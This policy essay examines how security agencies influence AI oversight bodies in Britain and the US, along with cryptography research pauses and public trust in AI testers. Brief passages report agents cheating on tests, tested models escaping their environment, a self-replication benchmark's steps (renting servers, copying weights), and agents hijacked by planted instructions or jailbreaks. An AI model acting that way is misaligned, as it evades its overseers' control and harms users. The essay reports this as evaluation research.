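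*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a separate paper from the Federation of American Scientists, addresses dependence on companies. It objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose, and it proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and provide funding. The federation wants to move testers away from developers in this paper, but in the other it would give part of the work to the Pentagon's own contractors. The two proposals are compatible if different people check the companies and the Pentagon, but neither proposal alone would produce a tester independent of both.

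Britain may face a mild version of the same problem. The UK institute, which tests models, will also have a significant role in shaping technical standards, according to a speech by the AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). As long as the institute can't fail a model or fine a developer, combining the two jobs does little harm and may save time. If Parliament gave it the power to stop a release, someone else should be able to review its standards.

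### Security backing and weight with companies

There is a good argument that testers need more backing from security agencies. A company can ignore a small civilian office that has no legal powers. It will find it harder to ignore a finding about cyberattacks that GCHQ or NSA analysts support, because those analysts know how real attackers work and can explain which flaws matter. They can also tell the company about threats that civilian testers are not allowed to see. Anthropic, for example, built a nuclear classifier with the NNSA, which offered knowledge the company could not get elsewhere.

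September's events support this argument, but they also show its limit. Anthropic appears to have gone along with an informal request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to delay British testing, although this cut off a tester it had worked with for years. Few civilian bodies could have got that result by asking. But oversight bodies that rely on a security institution's influence can't decide when it is used. The same office had earlier used its influence to stop the US center from publishing.

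A regulator with its own legal powers has less need to borrow authority from security agencies. Power companies listen to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because they can't run a reactor without its licence, whether or not the Pentagon supports the commission. Security backing therefore matters most to bodies like the three discussed here, which have little or no power to compel a developer. If they gained a legal right to obtain models, they could still ask GCHQ or the NSA for experts, and they could more easily refuse the agencies' other requests.

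It should be possible to measure how much security backing helps get flaws fixed. The UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It presumably reported some to developers on its own and others after working with the National Cyber Security Centre. If companies fixed the second group faster, and the flaws were about equally serious, the security backing was probably the reason. The institute could publish that comparison without describing the flaws.

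## Priorities: which risks the bodies study

An oversight body's priorities are how it divides its staff, tests and publications among different kinds of risk. Its teams and tests are better evidence of what it studies than its mandate, which sets out what the government wants it to study. Publications are the easiest evidence to find, but they give a skewed picture if officials withhold work on some subjects more than others.

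The share of a body's researchers who study one risk can shrink without any of that work stopping. Suppose 10 of a body's 50 researchers study AI's effects on society. If the body hires 50 more people to work on cyberattacks, the share studying society falls from 20% to 10%, but the same ten people carry on as before. This is addition, whereas moving those ten to cyberattacks would be displacement. Critics of security agencies usually mean displacement, which they can show only with evidence that the older work shrank.

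### The UK institute's new name and remit

The British government's November 2023 founding paper for the UK institute gave it four subjects to study: AI abilities that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, effects on society, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of human control. Effects on society included manipulation, biased outputs and discrimination. One of the case studies the institute published in February 2024 tested for bias and found that a language model gave a teenager different career advice depending on how the testers described the teenager's parents.

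On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications and not on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would deal with those issues through other programmes.

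| Risk | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | In the remit, and the main subject of tests | Still the main subject |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | A new criminal misuse team |
| Bias and discrimination | In the remit, with a little published work | Out of the remit |
| Persuasion and manipulation | In the remit | Not in Kyle's letter, but research continued |
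| Loss of human control | In the remit | Still in the remit |

The only clearly new partnership in the letter was with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which would do research with the new criminal misuse team. The institute was already working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess scientific abilities with both peaceful and military uses, and Kyle wrote that it would continue to work closely with such partners. He did not say whether the new team had new funding, so it may have expanded the institute's work or taken staff from other projects.

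Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its "focus from the start has been on security". Its early tests mostly fit that description. In May 2024 it published results for five models, covering chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, the models' ability to act on their own, and how easily users could defeat their safeguards. Neither these tests nor the joint tests with the US center later that year covered bias. But Hogarth did not mention that the institute's founding paper had promised a wider scope.

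Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, warned that the narrower approach could leave unaddressed a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through its own institute. Kyle had pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI, but a small grant competition is hardly a substitute for a body that can test models before their release.

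Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the dangers of military use of frontier models. But she warned that superficial testing could lead to these models being declared safe before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. She was concerned about the quality of the security work and did not necessarily oppose more of it.

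Nobody appears to have counted the institute's publications by type of risk before and after the change, but individual examples show that it still studied several subjects outside a narrow idea of security. Its May 2025 research agenda included "human influence" and "societal resilience" alongside cyberattacks, weapons science and crime. That July, its researchers and university colleagues released a study of political persuasion in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 issues. Training and prompting a model to persuade made more difference than tailoring its arguments to each person, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

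The institute also continued to study loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-replication into steps, such as renting a server, copying the model's weights onto it and earning money to pay for it. The best models at the time could do many of the steps but struggled to pass identity checks or to keep a copy running. The institute later launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

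Counting these examples wouldn't establish each category's share of the work, because some studies fit more than one category. A study of persuasion could fall under "society" or, if the coder had Russian propaganda in mind, under "security". The evidence for displacement is strongest for bias, which was dropped from the institute's remit, although the institute had never done much work on it.

A security agency probably did not bring this about. GCHQ had little obvious reason to object to work on bias and freedom of speech, but both topics featured in American conservatives' complaints about AI companies. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's announcement with Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris the same week, in which Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The former GCHQ officer who later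 led the institute arrived months after the announcement. Kyle also pushed the Alan Turing Institute towards defence that summer, which suggests that he had a policy of his own.

### The US center's new mission

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US center in June 2025. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (FedScoop), but he gave the center a mission more explicitly about national security than its old one. According to NIST (2025), the center was to be industry's main contact in government and to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security.

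Under its present mandate, the center must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The center must also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. The last two tasks are trade policy, and they give the center a reason unrelated to the NSA to judge American products leniently.

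The word "demonstrable" could lower the priority of loss of control, since nobody can demonstrate a catastrophe in advance. The center still does some work on the subject. It has published research on AI agents that cheat in tests, and in late 2026 it issued guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models.

Testing for weapons and cyber risks, which the center had planned from the beginning, remained part of its role after the change. Its work with outside researchers changed more. FedScoop wrote that the center's main role looked much the same, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also called it a continuation of the core mission under a new name.

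The center had a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and civil society groups, whose members signed research agreements with NIST. In March 2025, three months before the renaming, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new version of the agreement. It no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills that NIST expected of members, and it dropped work on tracing the origin of content and labelling AI-generated material. NIST had encouraged members in the earlier version to help find and fix discrimination by race, sex, age or wealth, but in the new one it gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". That July, the administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, as Brookings noted.

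In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety" from the consortium's name and required existing members to sign another amendment. According to NIST, the consortium will now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and will promote American AI. One of its six groups still has "bias" in its title. That group works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, so that analysts can use language models with confidence. This work is useful, but it covers errors that would mislead an intelligence analyst, which differ from errors that would lose someone a job or a loan.

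NIST also said it was "restarting" the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, so that group must have lapsed at some point. Reorganisation seems to have interrupted work on security as well as on other topics, so security did not simply displace the others.

The narrowing also started before President Trump returned to office. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, recalls the first workshop for the center in November 2023. NIST proposed a working group on "Society and Technology", and she asked that all the other groups cover bias and discrimination too. NIST did not adopt the idea, and the proposed group became one on "Safety & Security". Oduro thinks governments came to prioritise harms that threaten the state, a focus that allows for work on child sexual abuse images but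 not on discrimination. She does not attribute the change to any agency.

Judging by the available documents, the White House and the commerce secretary set the center's direction, and no document shows the Pentagon or an intelligence agency asking them to have the center stop studying bias. The change did suit the agencies in one way, because it left the center's tiny staff with less other work.

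### Evaluations of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directed the center to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The first large report, on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the main results:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
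- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their path. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
- With a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

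Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the report political and correctly noted that it contained no evidence of a backdoor or spyware. But a model without a backdoor can still be a bad choice for an agent with access to a company's email.

The comparison of safeguards partly reflected differences in business models. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can add filters and watch for abuse. The most informative comparison would be between DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, the only American model in the test that anyone could download. The test of political narratives looked for only one government's views, so a model that repeated official American claims would have scored well. Some of the benchmarks were private, so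 outsiders could not check them.

Later reports show that choosing a subject for political reasons need not determine the findings. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, NIST estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American leaders. It also found V4 cheaper to run than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In 2025 the center had reported that DeepSeek cost more. The center published this new cost result even though it was unwelcome to an administration that wants the world to buy American AI. The center also used two benchmarks that developers were unlikely to have seen, including one it had built.

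The center has also reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for which NIST published a "CCP alignment score". NIST's list of updates also includes two models from Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The center's recent publications mostly concern China, but they are a poor guide to how its staff spend their time, because the White House halted its public reports on American models in June 2026 while allowing work on Chinese models to appear.

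### Does security framing lower safety standards?

Security could also change priorities by changing how much danger people accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the supposed AI race with China has weakened safety standards, above all for military systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can call a system safe without a threshold, a level of risk above which someone must act.
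2. In a democracy, representative institutions should set the threshold, and engineers should only supply the numbers.
3. Those institutions have not set one for AI, so AI companies and AI safety groups have filled the gap with their own.
4. These groups justify loose standards by pointing to China and to speculative catastrophes, and replace precise engineering methods with vague ones.
5. Defence departments accept the vague methods in place of their own stricter standards.

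They conclude that armed forces will field systems that fail more often and are easier for an enemy to attack. Civilian standards may then decline too, because military and civilian engineers borrow from each other.

Khlaaf and Myers West take their example of a risk threshold from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the field of technological risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks of ordinary life. Engineers express similar limits as "safety integrity levels". At the strictest level, a safety system such as an emergency shutdown valve may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Three hundred trials without a failure would only support a limit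 of one in 100. Few published AI tests include anywhere near 30,000 trials.

However, failure rates are better suited to mechanical parts, such as valves, than to people who intend harm. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen will try one request after another until something works, so the chance that a safeguard fails depends on his effort and skill. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that societies have dealt with misuse before, in nuclear proliferation and cybercrime. That is true, but they did so mainly with inspections, secrecy and policing, and nobody set an acceptable rate of theft for nuclear weapons.

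The history of nuclear safety is also less democratic than the argument requires. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld its own experts' doubts about the reactor near Detroit, and its successor adopted formal safety goals only in 1986, nearly three decades after the first American nuclear power station opened. Still, the claim that elected institutions *should* decide does not depend on whether they did so promptly.

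The point about vague methods is the strongest part of the paper. In engineering, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI companies have used the term for arguments about general models with no stated use. Aviation authorities don't certify a "generic" vehicle, and a model's score on puzzles is weak evidence that it can pick out a tank in fog. But the UK institute and the US center mostly study whether a model could help someone do harm. For that, a test of general ability is a sensible start, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that such tests can be useful. A military buyer would be wrong, however, to treat the result as proof that the model will work in a weapon.

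The least certain part of the argument is whether buyers do this. The paper's main American example is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which evaluated generative AI and was replaced by a unit for "rapid" experimentation. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that few details are available on how that unit tests systems. They also cite Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, where journalists documented serious errors. That case does not show that AI safety groups' vocabulary lowered anyone's standards, because commanders under pressure to find targets already have enough reason to lower them.

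Parts of the paper are also out of date. It treats models that act on their own as speculation, but models being tested at OpenAI escaped their environment in July 2026. Security concerns have also since made the American government stricter in some cases, such as when it restricted two of Anthropic's models in June. When governments treat AI as a security matter, they seem to tighten control over what outsiders can do with a model but loosen control over their own use of it. If so, Khlaaf and Myers West are right about military use but wrong to expect lower standards everywhere.

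### Military exemptions

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. If a police force later uses an exempt system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The Act also covers a general model that a company sells to both armies and hospitals.

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. During the negotiations, member state governments added an exemption for national security. This meets one test of influence, because the text changed at the request of identifiable parties. But the governments' published positions do not show which of them acted on an intelligence agency's advice.

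The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, goes further by excluding "matters relating to national defence" entirely. The same article, Article 3, lets each country decide whether to apply the treaty to its national security activities, provided that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Britain, the United States and the EU signed the treaty on the first day.

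There are decent reasons for these exclusions. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, armed forces can't open a weapon's design to civilian inspectors, and the laws of war still apply. But the exclusions leave a gap similar to the one over bias. The UK institute and the US center look mainly at what criminals, terrorists and foreign states could do with a model, and Europe's civilian rules don't cover defence. If a military or intelligence system wrongly identifies someone as a threat, that person therefore has to rely on the agency that made the mistake, or on a court that may not see the evidence.

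### Pressure on cryptography research

An agency can also discourage research directly. The NSA tried this with cryptography in the late 1970s, when university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods that the agency could not control.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the main professional body of electrical engineers that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference might break arms export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford University spoke at the conference anyway and, on a lawyer's advice, presented his students' papers for them. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order after protests. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that the NSA wanted to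 fund part of his research. Adleman refused because he feared the agency would restrict what he published.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a compromise. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, though Davida dissented. The arrangement had no legal force, and open research grew through the 1980s. That research produced much of the encryption that now protects online banking and shopping, which suggests that the NSA would have done considerable damage if it had succeeded in restricting it.

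A similar dispute broke out in December 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and the US center that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

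A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, gives more detail from two unnamed sources. They said all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei, however, was unsure whether all three had. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do, and get a first look at any important finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

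The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against*). The agency said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies. It did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The evidence for the request therefore comes from unnamed sources, though several news organisations have reported it separately.

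VandeHei approved of the arrangement, and there is a good case for a short delay. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and moving banks and governments to stronger methods takes time. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The NSA probably influenced the companies, but they might have paused without a request, so the extent of its influence is unknown.

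Permanent rules would be harder to defend. If the NSA saw every weakness first, it could choose whether to fix it or exploit it. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quoted the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Researchers abroad would continue their work, while Americans without a clearance could no longer check whether their own encryption was safe.

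The NSA is in a stronger position than it was in 1980, when Inman had to persuade hundreds of academics who needed little more than paper and a university computer. Today much of the most advanced work depends on a few companies that have enormous data centers and need the government's goodwill to release their models. A private request to three of them could succeed where Meyer's letter failed. Those who want to judge whether the pause was justified could first check whether the NSA has set an end date and, if so, what it is.

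## Legitimacy: who trusts the oversight bodies and why

An oversight body has perceived legitimacy when the people it affects believe it has a right to its role and performs it properly. The UK institute and the US center need this more than most public bodies because they have little power to compel anyone. They rely on companies to volunteer their models, researchers to accept government pay, and other countries to believe their results.

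People can trust a body that doesn't deserve it. Companies built NIST's Dual_EC_DRBG random-number generator into security products while the NSA could probably predict its output, and most of their customers didn't know. A body that tests carefully may not be trusted, because few people have heard of it.

Support for a policy is weak evidence of trust in the institution that carries it out. Someone may want the government to test AI models but think an intelligence agency shouldn't do it. Cooperation from companies is weak evidence too. The companies that reportedly paused cryptography research at the NSA's request may have thought the agency was entitled to ask, or they may have worried that refusing would make it harder to release their next model.

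### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, "input" and "output". A decision has input legitimacy when people accept it because they or their elected representatives had a say in it, and output legitimacy when it solves a problem they care about. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, another political scientist, added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from making decisions through a fair process. Officials earn it by working openly, answering for mistakes and listening to outsiders.

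| Source of legitimacy | How security ties could raise it | How they could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Elected leaders direct the agencies, and some legislators can question them about secrets. | The public can't debate a secret threshold, and foreigners have no vote. |
| Fair procedure | Vetted staff and secure buildings reassure companies that their models won't leak. | Outsiders can't check the rules or challenge a decision. |
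| Results | Experts with secret knowledge find dangers that others miss. | The public never learns of the successes. |

Vivien Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results. Good procedure can't replace either, but bad procedure can damage belief in both. If she is right, officials may have made people doubt the White House framework's tests themselves by blacking out most of the 132 pages released about it. This prediction comes from a theory about the European Union, which its citizens already argue about. Most people have probably never heard of the US center, so the theory may not apply to it.

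### Whom the public wants to test AI

Gallup came closest to asking whom Americans trust to oversee AI in a 2025 national survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 72% of US adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. The figures add up to more than 100%, so people could choose more than one tester.

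Eric Schmidt, who had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, founded the project that sponsored the survey in 2021 to continue the commission's work. The sponsor's outlook probably didn't produce the survey's answers. A sponsor with this background might look for support for security agencies or for a race with China, but 80% of the sample preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and only 9% preferred speed.

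The 72% is hard to interpret because the survey's categories are broad. "Independent experts" could mean a university laboratory, a private testing firm or a defence contractor such as MITRE, and "the government" covers both NIST and the NSA. The survey therefore shows that Americans want someone besides the companies and the state to take part, but not which part of the state they prefer. The project and Gallup ran another survey in June 2026, of 3,152 adults. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust in AI, as distinct from trust in its testers, remained low and had hardly changed.

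Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, about a week after the commerce secretary restricted two of Anthropic's models. In the poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, while 16% thought the company should.

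Verasight also asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Most people have no settled view of who should judge a model, so a small change in wording could change many answers in any of these polls.

Republican voters also favor independent testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI rules, polled 750 of them in May and found that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, while 17% preferred voluntary tests by companies.

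Trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend partly on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government could regulate AI effectively. In September, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of US adults trusted information from government agencies.

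*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* gave Americans a choice of six arrangements for managing AI: their own government, another country's government, a company, a partnership of government and business, a partnership of several countries, or no oversight at all. They preferred the two partnerships, although they had also rated American dominance in AI as very important. The US center's mandate includes ensuring this dominance, so the public can apparently share an oversight body's goal and still prefer a different kind of body.

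The British polls cited here measure support for AI regulators, and none of their questions mentions GCHQ. In a 2024/25 survey reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, over 75% of people thought the government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, should oversee AI safety. NatCen, a British social research organisation, puts support for an independent regulator at 58%. In a later poll, reported in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. The gap between 58% and 89% probably reflects differences in the questions more than a change in opinion. The UK institute is not the kind of regulator respondents supported, since it can't enforce anything and ministers can direct it.

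### Do security ties damage trust?

The best evidence on the American public as a whole suggests that a link to the armed forces does not make an oversight body less trusted. Critics often assume that such a link, or one to the intelligence agencies, does. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,001 adults between 1 and 15 June. The table shows the share who had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in each institution.

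| Institution | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military | 61% | 88% | 42% |
| The presidency | 27% | 74% | 4% |
| Large technology companies | 20% | 29% | 13% |
| Congress | 9% | 14% | 4% |

Even Democrats trust the military about three times as much as they trust large technology companies. If the US center and a developer disagreed in public about a model, a general's support would probably help the center more than a senator's.

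But the Office of the National Cyber Director, the security institution that has intervened most visibly in AI testing, is part of the White House, not the military. It halted the center's reports and asked companies to hold models back from British testers. If people see it as the president's office, its involvement could reassure most Republicans and put off nearly all Democrats. The overall average would not show this split, and the pattern could reverse under the next president.

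People also seem to distinguish soldiers from spies and from the Department of Defense. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) surveyed 1,063 US adult citizens in February and reports each agency's net trust, which is the share who call it trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy. The Department of Defense scored +2, the NSA 0 and the CIA −10. YouGov offered a neutral answer, which explains part of the contrast with Gallup's 61%, but probably not all of it.

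YouGov didn't ask about NIST. The nearest comparisons are two other technical agencies in the Commerce Department: the weather and ocean agency NOAA, at +34, and the Census Bureau, at +19. If NIST has a similar reputation among people who know it, it has more to lose than to gain from an association with the NSA. But civilian scientific agencies don't always score well. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration each scored only +5, after years of argument about the pandemic.

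Only an older survey asked about these institutions and AI together. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 US adults. Of these, 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, compared with 49% for the US military and 44% for tech companies. Confidence in intelligence agencies was slightly lower than in the military. When asked who should manage the development and use of AI, 41% had confidence in tech companies and 26% in the federal government.

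This survey is often the best evidence available for the view that military ties are harmless, but it is now weak evidence. People who trust the military to build AI may not trust it to judge other people's models. General confidence in the military, as measured by Gallup, has also fallen since the survey, from 74% to 61%. Confidence in large technology companies has fallen from 32% to 20% since Gallup first asked about them in 2020, so people may no longer prefer companies to the federal government.

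Zhang and Dafoe also checked whether people who trusted these institutions were more supportive of AI, and found no relationship. This surprised them, because people who trust the regulators of genetically modified food tend to accept the food. *Conditional Values* (2026) suggests that some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to steer it, while others welcome it because they think existing institutions are corrupt and hope machines will be fairer. Averaging the two groups together could hide the link between trust and support. If so, making an oversight body more trusted would not necessarily make the public more enthusiastic about AI, and that enthusiasm would be a poor measure of the body's success.

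### What a national security framing changes

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about AI oversight in several ways on 10 and 11 June 2026. One question described government experts testing models for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The next described a "formal safety review" before release, without mentioning national security. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

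| Supported by | National security testing | Formal safety review |
|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 59% | 65% |
| Democrats | 56% | 64% |
| Independents | 56% | 65% |
| Republicans | 65% | 66% |

The security wording seems to reduce support among Democrats and independents and barely change it among Republicans, which fits the party split over the military. However, everyone answered the questions in the same order, and each question gave different arguments against the policy. The security version included a warning about government influence over private companies, which could have lowered support by itself. *The AI Safety Majority*, the group's summary, reports support between 59% and 78% across eight ways of asking about oversight. The security version had the lowest support, but the 78% came from a choice between "guardrails" and no regulation at all, which is a much easier choice.

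Foreign rivalry doesn't always make people want fewer rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most of 1,741 registered voters polled in February still chose safety rules when the question raised the possibility of falling behind China. Rivalry seems to matter more for weapons. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that support for autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% if other countries built them first.

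People can trust the military and still disagree with what the Pentagon does. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,976 US adults taken on 25 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In that poll, 47% said penalising the company for its limits on military use was government overreach, and 29% said it was necessary for national security.

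No published experiment appears to have tested how security ties affect trust in the UK institute, the US center or any similar body, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe the same model evaluation to every participant and vary only who ran it: NIST alone, NIST with the NSA, the NSA alone, or a university. They could also tell half of each group that the results were public and the other half that they were secret. Detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,600 people for each description. Asking separately whether the tester was competent, fair and answerable to the public would show which kind of legitimacy had changed.

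### Legislators and civil society

Members of Congress who have commented on the center mostly want to strengthen it, and few object to the security agencies' involvement. On 7 October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees NIST, published six principles for governing frontier AI. They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

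Six days later Cantwell and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and to the White House science director. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* summarises their priorities. They wanted the center to have enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted the center and the Energy Department's laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks, with help from qualified outside testers.

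The senators addressed the letter to Clayton, treating an intelligence chief as the person in charge of AI safety, and they did not challenge his role in either request. Rounds asked for a stronger civilian tester, though he might have been expected to favour the Pentagon. Senator Budd, another Republican, had already praised the NSA while asking the White House to let the center publish. All three senators seem to want security expertise and a civilian body that can check it. Congress has never voted to establish the center, and doing so could give it more legitimacy than letters can.

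Civil society groups have mostly directed their distrust at companies and the president's circle. In a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026), a coalition including Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for mandatory, transparent and independent evaluations under government standards, because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The signers cited national security as a reason to act but didn't say which part of the government should set the standards.

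The Brennan Center is more critical of the agencies in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but mainly on grounds of competence and fair dealing. It argues that a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leaders in 2025 could weaken the agency's part in the testing, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. It also worries that AI developers who have donated to President Trump could plead their case to him directly. It would prefer Congress to set up and fund an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them. Its concern about the damage to the NSA suggests that it still sees some role for the agency.

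Critics of the UK institute's name change worried about which risks it would stop studying and how that would affect particular groups of people. Even a good secret test of cyberattacks, for example, does not help someone who expects an AI system to reject their job application unfairly.

### Researchers and companies

AI researchers trust the military much less than the public does. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading conferences. In autumn 2019, they asked how much each institution could be trusted to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the public had given it 1.56. The researchers gave scientific associations more than 2.

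The researchers' objections depended on the type of military work. While 58% strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Testing whether a chatbot can help a terrorist is very different from building a weapon, so most of them would probably not refuse to do it just because the NSA was involved. They were also less concerned than the public about competition between the United States and China, so a testing body that presents itself as part of that competition may appeal more to voters than to the researchers it wants to hire.

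These answers are seven years old, and only 17% of the researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted took part. Familiarity may also soften opposition. *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a CSET survey from the same period, found that AI professionals who knew more about the Defense Department were more positive about work it funded, though people who dislike the military may avoid learning about it. The UK institute has kept over 100 technical staff since it put "Security" in its name, which suggests the name did not drive many researchers away, though nobody can count those who never applied because of it.

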